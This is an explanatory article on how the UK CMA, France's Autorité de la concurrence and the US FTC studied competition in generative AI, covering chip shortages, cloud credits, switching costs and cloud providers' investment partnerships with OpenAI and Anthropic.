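# Competition authorities' market studies of generative AI: computing power, cloud deals and concentration

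## The three studies and the powers behind them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Products such as the chatbot ChatGPT run on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. Training one takes a great deal of computing power. Most companies that train them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent that power from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. All three also build their own AI models, and together they have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2023, competition authorities asked whether firms that already dominated older digital markets might also come to control this one.

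Three competition authorities have published long studies of generative AI. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *AI Foundation Models* in September 2023, followed in April 2024 by a short update paper and the longer *AI Foundation Models Technical update report*. France's Autorité de la concurrence adopted its *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* in June 2024. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025. None of these documents is a ruling on whether a company broke the law.

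### Studies, antitrust cases and merger reviews

A market study is an inquiry into how a whole sector works. An authority can open one without suspecting any company of breaking the law, and nothing it publishes is binding. Antitrust cases and merger reviews concern particular companies and can end in orders against them, so the authority must first prove its case. The table compares market studies, antitrust cases and merger reviews under US rules, which the FTC (2025) sets out in a memo on its powers.

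| | What sets it off | What the authority must prove | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market study | Interest in a sector | Nothing | Findings, advice, recommendations |
| Antitrust case | "Reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law | That the conduct was illegal | An order to stop; court penalties if the company disobeys |
| Merger review | An acquisition, which the companies must report in advance if it is large enough | That the deal may substantially lessen competition | A court order halting the deal, or an order to sell what the buyer acquired |

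In a contested antitrust case, FTC lawyers argue the charge before an administrative law judge in something close to a trial. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, and the company can then appeal to a federal appeals court. The company can also settle by accepting an order without admitting liability. Merger review concerns how a deal may affect competition in the future. The companies notify the government and wait, and the agencies can prolong the wait by demanding more documents.

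Both routes are awkward for generative AI. In Europe, authorities usually charge a single powerful firm with abuse of a dominant position, which requires them to show first that the firm dominates a market. The Autorité de la concurrence thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about how to define the markets in generative AI or who has power in them. Under merger control, a buyer needs advance approval only if the investment gives it de facto control and the deal exceeds certain size thresholds, so a cloud provider that takes a minority stake in an AI developer may not need approval. A market study avoids both problems because it doesn't have to meet a legal test.

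British law blurs the line a little. Current guidance from the CMA (2026) describes three tools for examining a market:

- A market review is short and high-level. Firms give evidence voluntarily and there is no statutory deadline.
- A market study, in the CMA's narrower sense of the term, comes with powers to demand information and must finish within 12 months.
- A market investigation can take 18 months, or 24 with an extension, and at the end the CMA can impose remedies on firms. The test is whether something in the market harms competition, so it can act without finding that anyone broke the law.

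The CMA's work on AI appears to be a market review. The CMA called it an "initial review" and said its evidence came from stakeholders and public information. This kind of review allowed the CMA to propose principles to the industry, which it did, but not to order anyone to follow them.

The FTC had stronger powers. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports and answer questions in writing, even when it has no enforcement purpose. A company can petition to limit or quash the order, but if it ignores the order, it eventually owes a penalty for each day it fails to respond.

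### How each authority gathered its evidence

The CMA opened its review on 4 May 2023, after a government white paper published in March had asked British regulators to consider how they could support the development and use of AI. It took submissions until 2 June. Before reporting on 18 September, it engaged with more than 70 stakeholders, including developers, businesses that use foundation models, consumer groups and academics, and reviewed recent AI research. It left safety, privacy and copyright to other regulators.

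Much of the 2023 report consists of open questions, such as whether models will keep getting larger, whether open-source models will remain a key part of the market, and whether firms that both make models and sell products built on them would have an incentive to weaken competitors who need the same models. For each theme, the CMA described a range of possible outcomes, from encouraging to worrying. This was sensible when ChatGPT was less than a year old, but it also makes the report hard to prove wrong.

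In a second round, the CMA met over 30 stakeholders to discuss the first report, held a workshop with 45 people from civil society and universities, sought views in the United States, and returned to about 20 stakeholders in 2024. By April it had become less neutral and named three risks, all concerning the reach of a few large technology firms. According to its case page, it has since continued to monitor AI markets and has made that work part of its other activities.

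The Autorité moved faster, adopting its opinion on 28 June 2024, less than five months after it began. It had opened the inquiry on its own initiative in February and run a public consultation from 8 February to 22 March. Around 40 stakeholders and 10 associations replied. Officials also interviewed companies, government departments and other competition authorities, and the Autorité heard representatives of Google, Microsoft, the French AI developer Mistral AI, the telecoms company Orange, the start-up association France Digitale and a directorate of the French government. The opinion concentrates on how models are made and only briefly covers the products that consumers use.

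The strength of both European studies is their breadth. The CMA and the Autorité could hear from cloud providers, their rivals, their customers and start-ups that wanted to become customers. But all of these contributors had interests, and they chose what to tell. Start-ups gain if regulators think chips are hard to get, while cloud providers gain if regulators think supply is plentiful. The Autorité often quotes contributors without naming them, so readers can't take the source's interests into account.

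An enforcement case can establish what a particular company did. In a separate 2024 decision on Google's dealings with the press, the Autorité established that Google had used content from publishers and news agencies to train the model behind its chatbot without notifying them. The opinion, by contrast, mostly describes practices that "could" restrict competition. The Autorité says it aimed to improve understanding of the sector and outline risks, without classifying anyone's behaviour under competition law.

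The FTC studied three partnerships in depth, Microsoft's with OpenAI and the separate ones that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic, because press reports suggested that these were the largest of their kind. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide the contracts and side letters, explain every strategic reason for the deals, and hand over the analyses that senior managers had received on how the deals would affect competition. The orders also asked for papers going back to January 2022 on exclusivity and on each company's willingness to supply others, and for whatever the companies had already given to other governments. The FTC received material until September 2024, and its staff added public information up to January 2025.

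A consultation would be unlikely to produce much of this, because companies do not usually volunteer what their executives told the board. The published report, however, shows only part of what the FTC saw. Staff redacted, aggregated or anonymised the material to protect trade secrets, so a typical passage refers to "at least one" partnership or an unnamed cloud provider, and its footnote cites only a "Respondent Document Submission". The FTC had demanded the contracts themselves, but the investment sums it printed come from press releases, company filings and newspapers.

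The choice of companies limits the study more than the redactions do. The FTC sent no orders to the AI developers that compete with the cloud providers' partners, though they would be the ones to know if a cloud provider had deprived them of computing power. Even within the partnerships, staff sometimes had nothing to compare the documents with. They found that some of the AI developers' discounts on computing were significantly larger than certain discounts that cloud providers advertise. But they could not tell whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good prices, because the study did not collect that information.

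FTC staff acknowledged that the report "is not a formal legal or economic analysis", and they discussed possible effects on competition separately in Section 5, "Areas to Watch". The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the report, but two of them objected to Section 5. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, "or even about the partnerships themselves", and told readers to skip the section or read it with great scepticism. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared the objection but thought the report valuable for its closer look at a handful of important deals.

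Ferguson is right on the question of proof, as the staff acknowledged by writing "could" and "might". But his point is a weaker argument for leaving the section out, since a large part of a study's purpose is to point to things worth watching. Lina Khan, the chair at the time, used bolder language than the staff, saying in the FTC announcement that the report sheds light on how such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The staff had reported only "indications" that the partners' needs "may have, at times" left little capacity for others.

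Among other authorities, Portugal's Autoridade da Concorrência published a study of generative AI on 5 November 2023, and the European Commission issued a call for contributions in January 2024. The Autorité de la concurrence consulted both while preparing its opinion.

### The supply chain

FTC staff divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. These layers involve two kinds of computing work, training and inference. Training creates the model. A program makes predictions about a huge body of data, compares them with the right answers, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Inference is using the finished model, which happens every time somebody types a question into a chatbot. Before inference, developers often fine-tune the model with a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset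 to fit it to a particular task.

Training costs come before any revenue and vary enormously. One contributor told the Autorité that a model with around 70 billion weights needed 1,000 to 2,000 specialised chips for a few weeks. FTC staff quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in April 2024 that the models then in training cost closer to $1 billion each. Inference costs depend on how many people use the model, whereas many digital services can add a user for next to nothing. A generative AI developer therefore keeps needing computing power for as long as its product sells.

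The specialised chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed them for computer graphics, but they can do thousands of calculations in parallel, which training and inference require. Nvidia is the leading designer and AMD a smaller one, and both leave the manufacturing to companies such as TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia's widely used programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, which ties customers to them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also designed AI chips, but when the FTC staff wrote, customers could use those only through the designer's own cloud. Chips of every kind were scarce while the authorities were working, and the CMA added hardware to its second diagram of the supply chain after leaving it out of the first.

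Cloud providers place the chips in data centres and supply the networks, cooling and power to run them. The large providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The Autorité also lists IBM, the French firms OVHcloud and 3DS Outscale, and CoreWeave, which specialises in AI. A few companies, including Meta, have big enough data centres to do without a cloud provider. Researchers can sometimes use a public supercomputer, such as France's Jean Zay, which is free if they publish their work.

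In the data and model layer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI compete with Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of the training data comes from public sources such as web pages. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which FTC staff estimated to be roughly 11 trillion words. Some developers publish a model's weights so that others can run and adapt it. Others keep the weights private and sell access, as all five companies in the FTC study did with their flagship models.

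The public sees applications such as ChatGPT, Mistral's Le Chat, or the AI-written answers in Google's search results. A business can build an application without training its own model by using a model platform, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, used Amazon's platform, Bedrock, to build a voice assistant. Microsoft and Google run similar platforms. A cloud provider can therefore rent computing power to an AI developer, sell that developer's models to business customers, and list its own models beside them.

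The Autorité placed Alphabet and Microsoft along the entire chain, and Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia only in parts of it. Amazon's placement is debatable, because the FTC staff describe it working in all four layers: designing chips, renting out computing power, training its own models and putting a chatbot into its shopping app. OpenAI and Anthropic worked mainly in the upper two layers, models and applications, and by January 2025 both had relied entirely on cloud providers for computing at the scale they needed.

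## Access to chips and cloud computing

All three authorities feared that cloud providers could use their control of computing power against AI developers that compete with them or their partners. This would be foreclosure, the technical term for weakening rivals by denying them an input or customers, or by worsening the terms on which they get either.

A cloud provider could disadvantage rival AI developers in stages. While chips are scarce, it would supply its own researchers, its partner and its biggest customers first. Smaller developers would come in through free trial credits, write software for the provider's chips and store their data in its data centres. When the credits ran out, they would stay even if the price went up, because leaving would mean rewriting the software and paying to take the data out. No authority reported a provider that had done all of this to a rival. The authorities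 had good evidence of the chip shortage but much less evidence of how cloud providers used the shortage.

### The shortage

Developers could not avoid the shortage by using ordinary processors. One contributor told the Autorité de la concurrence that training generative AI would take a thousand times longer without GPUs. The authority's opinion gives a price of €30,000 to €40,000 for an H100, then Nvidia's benchmark chip, and training a foundation model took several thousand of them. At that price, 3,000 chips cost around €100 million, before electricity, cooling and a building to put them in. Because of this expense, and because newer chips may soon make them obsolete, most AI developers rent chips instead of buying them.

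Developers also told the CMA that they had trouble getting the newest chips, and some blamed a lack of manufacturing capacity. The CMA cited press reports of waits of up to a year for an H100.

FTC staff described waits of several months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. One developer told reporters that getting access was "literally not possible" without an existing contract or advance payment. The staff dated the waits to late 2023, but the article they cited appeared in April 2023, before the CMA opened its review. Their later evidence comes from the cloud providers. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, and Amazon said in October 2024 that almost everyone had less capacity than demand, mainly because chips were in short supply.

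A shortage is not anticompetitive in itself, and this one began when demand grew rapidly after ChatGPT's release and supply did not keep up. But a shortage reduces the revenue a cloud provider loses by turning a customer away. Normally that revenue goes to a competing provider. When every data centre is full, another customer takes the chips at once, and the rejected start-up cannot find capacity elsewhere. The theory of foreclosure is therefore most plausible under the conditions of 2023, and becomes weaker as supply catches up.

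In 2024 there were already some signs that access was getting easier. The CMA noted that AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all released or announced new AI chips, and that developers were building smaller models that need less computing power. Contributors to the French inquiry expected access to become less of a problem as competition among chip suppliers grew. But the largest models kept needing more computing power. According to Stanford figures cited by the Autorité, Google's Gemini Ultra, released in late 2023, took nearly seven million times as much computation to train as its 2017 Transformer model.

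The three studies cannot show whether supply had grown faster than demand by December 2026, because their latest evidence of a shortage is more than two years old.

### Who gets the chips

Only the FTC had internal evidence of how cloud providers allocated their computing capacity. In one internal document, a provider called it a "problem" that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and wrote of "hoarding behavior". In 2023 a provider, possibly the same one, wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed bursts of capacity to train or fine-tune their models but could not commit to long-term deals.

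Neither remark seems to describe a plan to exclude anyone. The provider listed its failure to serve start-ups among its difficulties, which a company trying to deny them chips would be unlikely to do. It mentioned a commercial obstacle, which was that the start-ups could not sign long contracts. Because of the redactions, readers can't tell whether the hoarders included OpenAI or Anthropic. The staff did not know whether the provider had since made more capacity available to start-ups.

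A start-up without chips is still at a disadvantage, even if its supplier regrets this. Pricing also puts start-ups at a disadvantage. FTC staff found that Google publicly offered around 56% off certain GPU services to customers who committed for three years. A young company that is unsure it will last that long can't easily take the offer.

The staff then described how partnerships might worsen a shortage of computing power. A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer profits when that developer does well, so it might limit what it sells to the developer's competitors. Restrictions that make it hard for the largest AI developers to buy from other clouds could also do harm, because those clouds would lose customers that would help them expand, and everyone else may find it harder to get computing power. The staff added that these effects would depend on what substitutes were available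 and how strongly cloud providers and AI developers competed.

The CMA suggested that large technology firms that control computing power might also withhold it to protect their older businesses, such as search engines and office software, which AI could disrupt. For example, a firm could gain by denying computing power to a developer whose model might become the basis of a rival search engine, even if the firm had no partner to protect. The CMA described this as a risk and cited no instance of it.

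The cloud providers were spending heavily to sell more computing power, which makes a general refusal to supply hard to believe. According to figures collected by FTC staff, Microsoft's capital expenditure reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI, and Alphabet's reached $13 billion. This spending doesn't rule out favouritism, because a provider can expand quickly and still serve its partner first.

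### Nvidia's position

The Autorité found that large technology companies could buy GPUs in bulk and negotiate preferential agreements with Nvidia. Meta was planning to install 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, a purchase that one press estimate put at about $9 billion. Yet even companies of that size, including cloud providers, could struggle to get enough GPUs, which was one reason why they designed their own chips.

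The Autorité went further on Nvidia than on the cloud providers. It said Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train foundation models, though it did not formally define the market. France Digitale, the start-up association, had interviewed some 40 companies and warned of price fixing, restricted supply, unfair contract terms and discrimination between customers. The Autorité reported these as potential risks but did not say that Nvidia had done any of them.

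It also reported concern about Nvidia's investments in specialist cloud providers such as CoreWeave. France Digitale claimed that Nvidia's preferred partners could offer GPU access 80% more cost-effectively than general-purpose clouds, which smaller clouds in particular would find hard to match. But developers looking for an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google would welcome a cheap specialist cloud, at least for as long as Nvidia keeps favouring it.

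In September 2023 the Autorité's investigators carried out a dawn raid, or unannounced inspection, in the graphics card sector. The Autorité confirmed in its opinion nine months later that they were still examining the sector closely. An inspection lets officials collect evidence but does not establish guilt. The Autorité did not name a target in the opinion and left the allegations to that separate investigation.

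### Free credits

A cloud credit is an allowance that lets a customer use a provider's services free of charge for a set period. The Autorité documented the offers in some detail:

- Google offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 over two years, $150,000 more than it offered other start-ups.
- Amazon's programme for start-ups went up to $100,000, with up to $300,000 more for those that used its own AI chips.
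- Microsoft offered up to $150,000.

Amazon's bonus deserves the most attention, because it pays start-ups to write software for chips that its competitors don't offer.

The harm is less well documented than the offers. The Autorité reasoned that credits encourage start-ups to choose the cloud provider that offers the most, even when another might suit them better in the long run, and that technical and price barriers then keep them from switching. This is plausible, and the Autorité had raised the same concern in its 2023 opinion on the cloud sector. But it gave no figures on how many start-ups wanted to leave and could not, and some presumably stay because they like the service.

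The sums are also small compared with the cost of training a large model. At the prices contributors quoted, $350,000 would buy about eight to ten H100s. The credits go further than that because renting chips is cheaper than buying them, but they would still cover only a small part of training a model that needs thousands of chips for weeks. They probably matter most to start-ups that fine-tune existing models or build applications on them.

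France had already passed a law on the digital sector in May 2024, the SREN law, which limits cloud credits to one year and forbids providers to attach exclusivity conditions to them. On its face, a two-year programme such as Google's would exceed that limit. The EU had no equivalent rule. The Autorité recommended that the DGCCRF, the French government directorate that polices unfair trading, watch AI credits in particular when it enforces the SREN law.

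### The cost of leaving

Switching costs are the money, time and contractual penalties a customer bears when it changes supplier. Cloud commitments and exclusivity terms in contracts between cloud providers and their AI partners add to these costs, but a developer with no such contract can still find it hard to move.

Software is the best-documented obstacle to switching chips. Nvidia said in 2023 that four million developers were using CUDA, and a contributor told the Autorité that AMD's equivalent, ROCm, was very little used. A developer that leaves Nvidia has to rewrite the code that communicates directly with the chips. The FTC staff found the same problem with Neuron, the software for Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips.

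CUDA and Neuron affect competition between clouds differently, however. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all buy Nvidia's chips, so a developer that relies on CUDA can change cloud without changing chips. Neuron works only with chips that, when the FTC staff wrote, customers could rent only from Amazon, so a developer that relied on it could not leave Amazon's cloud without also changing chips. If Amazon or Google sold their chips more widely, customers would be less tied to their clouds, but the software would still tie them to the chips.

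Nvidia's rivals and customers have been working to reduce dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs. OpenAI released Triton, an open-source alternative, and a group that includes Google and Intel set out to build open-source tools for several kinds of AI chip. If such tools work well, developers have less code to rewrite when they switch chips.

Some cloud services make it harder for customers to switch providers. The Autorité described automated tools that help a company create or fine-tune a model without giving the company a copy. The company can run the model only on the provider's infrastructure, and if it leaves, it has to create the model again from scratch.

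The FTC staff used OpenAI as evidence of how long a move between cloud providers can take. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In December 2020, 17 months later, a change to OpenAI's public code for GPT-2, an early language model, was labelled "move to azure". The staff inferred that the migration was still under way.

That inference is clever, but the evidence for it is weak. One edit to the code of an older model doesn't show how much work remained, what it cost or whether OpenAI was in a hurry. It does suggest that even a well-funded developer with its new supplier's support may not finish moving quickly.

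Egress fees, also called data-transfer charges, are what customers pay a cloud provider to take their data out. They are a concern for developers who store enormous datasets, but the FTC had almost no evidence about their effect. Its staff noted that people had raised the fees in a 2023 consultation on cloud computing, and that AI developers might consider them before switching providers. The staff did not report that the fees had stopped OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else from leaving.

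Cloud switching fees are about to matter less in Europe. France's SREN law bars providers from charging more than their actual costs when a customer moves data to its own systems or to another provider. That rule lapses on 12 January 2027, when the EU's Data Act is due to abolish switching charges altogether. The Data Act also has rules to make cloud services work together, but software that depends on one company's chips would still have to be rewritten to run on another's.

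### Supercomputers and model platforms

The Autorité recommended that governments invest further in public supercomputers across Europe as an alternative to the commercial cloud. It suggested letting companies use them for a fee, as long as academic research kept priority. It also wanted operators to favour projects that publish their models openly.

There is some evidence that public supercomputers can help developers train models. Researchers at CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school, trained a bilingual model called CroissantLLM on the Jean Zay supercomputer. But Jean Zay's planned extension had only 1,456 H100 chips, while Meta trained Llama 3 using two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each. Users also get time on a supercomputer for only a few weeks or months, so they can train a model there but can't run a chatbot for customers. One contributor said that many French start-ups trained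 on a supercomputer and then turned to private clouds, including Amazon's, to sell their services. Public supercomputers therefore help researchers and smaller developers, but do little to reduce reliance on commercial clouds for inference.

In its other main proposal, the Autorité asked the European Commission to consider bringing model platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes obligations on very large platforms, or "gatekeepers". The Commission can act faster under the DMA because the law forbids certain conduct in advance, so it doesn't have to prove an abuse each time.

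The EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to listed types of service, and model platforms are not on the list. Cloud computing is, and France's Autorité de la concurrence thought that some model platforms might count as cloud computing. The Commission could then designate a provider that exceeds the law's size thresholds, or one that falls below them after a market investigation. It would have to check that the platform connects businesses with end users. If model platforms did not fit, the EU would have to amend the law to cover them.

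How urgent this is depends on how much developers need the platforms. The Autorité saw them emerging as the only way for developers to reach consumers or businesses. That seems too strong, since the same opinion describes OpenAI and Mistral AI offering their own chatbots. Two months earlier, the CMA had called the platforms "relatively nascent" and said only that they might come to control distribution.

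By June 2024 the Commission had not designated any company as a gatekeeper for cloud computing. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, although neither met the size thresholds. It also opened a separate inquiry into whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud services. These inquiries concern cloud computing in general, so they address the Autorité's proposal only indirectly.

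### From AI studies to cloud inquiries

When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its technical report in April 2024, it was already conducting a market investigation into cloud services, and the brief included the likely effect of foundation models. The CMA also said it might consider computing power when deciding where to use its new powers over digital markets.

The CMA's cloud investigation ended in July 2025. The inquiry group found that technical barriers and egress fees made it harder for customers to switch providers, and that Microsoft's software licensing put competing clouds at a disadvantage. It recommended that the CMA consider using its new powers on Amazon and Microsoft. These findings about the overall cloud market strengthen the case that customers have difficulty changing providers, but they do not establish that either company withheld chips from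 a competing AI developer.

Electricity may also become a bottleneck. The Autorité warned in its 2024 opinion that AI's growing need for energy could create new barriers to entry, either through cost or because large technology firms move into energy supply. Its December 2025 study of AI's energy use and environmental impact covered grid connections and the price of power. As with chips, the worry is that if grid connections are scarce, companies that can sign large contracts early will get them first.

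Competition authorities from the G7 countries also discussed the concentrated control of crucial AI inputs at their 2024 summit, which Italy chaired. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, they adopted a communiqué committing themselves to protect competition in the sector. They met again in Paris on 4 December 2026 for a summit on key inputs into AI, which the Autorité hosted and announced in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

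## Investment deals between cloud providers and AI developers

A cloud provider that invests in an AI developer becomes its shareholder as well as its supplier and, often, its competitor. The table gives the main public facts, as of January 2025, about the three deals that FTC staff studied. A cloud commitment is the developer's promise to spend a set sum on the provider's services.

| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
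|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Reported cloud commitment | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Investor's stake | A share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |
| Exclusive cloud supplier | Yes, until January 2025 | No | No |

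Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested.

### The terms

None of the investors had formal control. Microsoft could not appoint a director to OpenAI's board, according to the CMA's merger decision *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which sets out many of the deal's terms. Microsoft could send a non-voting observer from December 2023 until July 2024. Amazon had a right to be consulted on Anthropic's significant business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* explains that Anthropic also had to notify Amazon of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

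According to press reports, all three investors also took a share of revenue, including sales through the developer's own API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

Microsoft had the strongest exclusive rights. It had been OpenAI's only cloud provider since 2019 and held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. FTC staff also found a parity clause in at least one partnership. Under this clause, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep substantially better models for its own customers. This removed one of the developer's best ways to persuade customers to buy from it directly.

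In return, the developers got computing at a discount. OpenAI also got a supercomputer built for its exclusive use, which Microsoft announced in 2020 and ranked among the five most powerful publicly known.

The providers gained access to their partners' models and research methods, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. At least one described its deal as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. Executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. This is among the more worrying evidence in the study because it suggests that a partnership can replace a provider's own competing model as well as finance its partner's.

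The companies routinely shared other information. At least one provider could see how many customers its partner had, and one looked at weekly revenue trends. At least one deal let employees spend most of their time working inside the other company, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology.

The companies also designed chips together. Anthropic advised Amazon on future versions of its Trainium chips, and OpenAI helped Microsoft refine a chip called Maia. At least one provider wanted to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. If that competitor was Nvidia, this part of the deal may have helped competition.

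### Circular spending

Amazon's first investment in Anthropic is an example of what FTC staff call circular spending, in which money returns to the investor. Amazon invested $4 billion, with $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. Anthropic reportedly promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, which would return as much cash to Amazon as it invested.

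Amazon still has to supply the computing, so its stake isn't free:

$4 billion invested − $4 billion in cloud revenue + cost of the computing = cost of the computing

If each dollar of cloud sales costs Amazon 60 cents in chips, buildings and electricity, its net outlay is $2.4 billion for a stake that nominally cost $4 billion.

But this calculation holds only if Amazon would not otherwise have sold that computing power. If other customers were waiting to rent the same chips at the same price, as is more likely during a shortage, Amazon would have earned the $4 billion anyway, and the investment would have cost it the full $4 billion.

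An outsider therefore cannot calculate Amazon's profit from the totals without also knowing what the computing cost Amazon to provide, how large a discount Anthropic received, how much Anthropic would have spent with Amazon anyway, and what the stake eventually earned. The calculation would also have to account for timing, because Amazon paid within about six months and gets its money back over five years.

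At least one provider told the press that it negotiated investments and cloud commitments separately, but FTC staff found documents that suggest otherwise. One provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. According to another document, the provider risked little by building data centres for its partner, since it could resell the capacity or use it internally.

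Circular spending, in which a developer spends a cloud provider's investment on that provider's computing, affects the developer much as if it had received part of the investment in computing. This is not harmful in itself, but it raises a competition concern because few other companies can make the same offer. A small cloud provider might match Amazon's price for computing but is unlikely to have billions of dollars to invest in the developer.

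### What worried the FTC staff

FTC staff feared that partnerships could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. In discussing engineers, they pointed to several deals in which a cloud provider hired a start-up's leaders. In 2024 the chief executives of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI went to Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal. These deals were separate from the three partnerships, so they show how much the providers wanted scarce staff but are weak evidence of what the partnerships did.

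The main benefit for developers in the partnerships was access to inputs. They got computing power on a scale that few could afford, and their providers' engineers helped them when systems failed. At least one company believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough computing power to do so. If that is right, the deals helped create some of the strongest competitors to the cloud providers' own models.

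The staff also worried about switching costs. A developer that must spend a fixed sum with one provider gains little from a cheaper offer elsewhere, because it still owes the first provider the money. An exclusivity clause forbids it from using a second provider. The staff suggested that developers might have accepted longer commitments than they wanted because the investment came with them. But a long commitment also gives the provider a reason to build capacity and offer a discount. Anthropic used both Amazon and Google despite its commitments to each.

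Their remaining concern was providers' access to sensitive information. A provider that knows which of its partner's products sell best can adjust its own. One provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, and another document mentioned the risk of a provider "cloning" its partner's research. Providers can also see how often customers use each model sold through their platforms, which exposes developers that have no partnership with them. Microsoft's platform listed nearly 1,700 models in May 2024.

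Some information sharing is hard to avoid, because companies cannot design a chip together without discussing what it must do. The developers also wanted the business customers that the platforms could bring. The published evidence shows that providers received sensitive information and that at least one planned to use its partner's output, but not that any developer lost sales as a result.

Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak rejected the section on these concerns as speculation. They accepted the description of the deals' terms but did not defend the deals. Ferguson thought AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the large technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not control AI innovators to protect themselves. He also feared that hasty regulation would strangle the AI industry or drive it abroad. Holyoak proposed that future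 work examine a different topic, whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict consumers' free speech.

In a blog post accompanying the report, FTC staff listed questions they had not answered. They wanted to know what effects committed spending, egress fees and cloud credits have, how cloud providers share information between their investment, cloud and AI teams, and whether the providers steer customers towards their own models.

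### How the UK merger inquiries ended

The CMA looked at five deals under its merger powers. It can decide whether a deal may substantially lessen competition only if the deal qualifies as a merger under British law. To qualify, one company must gain at least "material influence" over the other's commercial policy, which can happen without a majority of the votes. The deal must also meet one of two size tests: either the target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold (£70 million in the Anthropic cases), or the two companies together account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service.

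| Deal | Decision | Did it qualify as a merger? | Ruling on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral AI | May 2024 | No: no material influence | None |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | Yes | Cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | No: turnover and share of supply too low | None |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No: no material influence | None |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | No: no increase in control to the next level | None |

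Inflection is the only case in which the CMA cleared a deal based on its effects on competition. Microsoft had hired some of the start-up's staff and acquired certain assets without buying the company. The law firm Weil explains that the legal difficulty was whether a team of employees could be an "enterprise", which the merger rules require. By treating the deal as a merger, the CMA signalled that a company can't necessarily avoid review by hiring a start-up's staff.

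In the Mistral case, the CMA said a supplier could gain material influence over a developer without owning many of its shares. A contract for computing or distribution could be enough if it made the developer so dependent that the supplier could influence its commercial policy. The CMA applied the same test to Google and Anthropic and gave weight to their contracts not being exclusive. Anthropic's UK turnover was also too low to meet the turnover test, according to the CMA's statement in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation*. The CMA left open whether the companies met the share of supply test.

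The CMA's Amazon decision had a narrower basis. It left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the deal met neither the turnover test nor the share of supply test. A future deal may meet the turnover test. Anthropic's worldwide revenue reached $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and a UK share of less than 1% would exceed the £70 million threshold applied to the Amazon deal.

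In its Microsoft–OpenAI inquiry, the CMA was concerned that Microsoft could withhold OpenAI's models from competing cloud providers and software companies. If customers chose a cloud for its models, those competitors would lose business even if their other services were just as good.

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but by the time the CMA investigated, it was too late to review the deal on that basis. The CMA therefore had to assess whether Microsoft's influence had increased to de facto control, meaning the ability to determine OpenAI's policy.

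The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and within days the board reinstated him. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been influential but had not driven events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign.

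The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a collaboration with another software company, and the collaboration did not go ahead, though the public version of the decision redacts much of the context. However, OpenAI made a deal with Apple, raised money from new investors and found other sources of computing power. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it.

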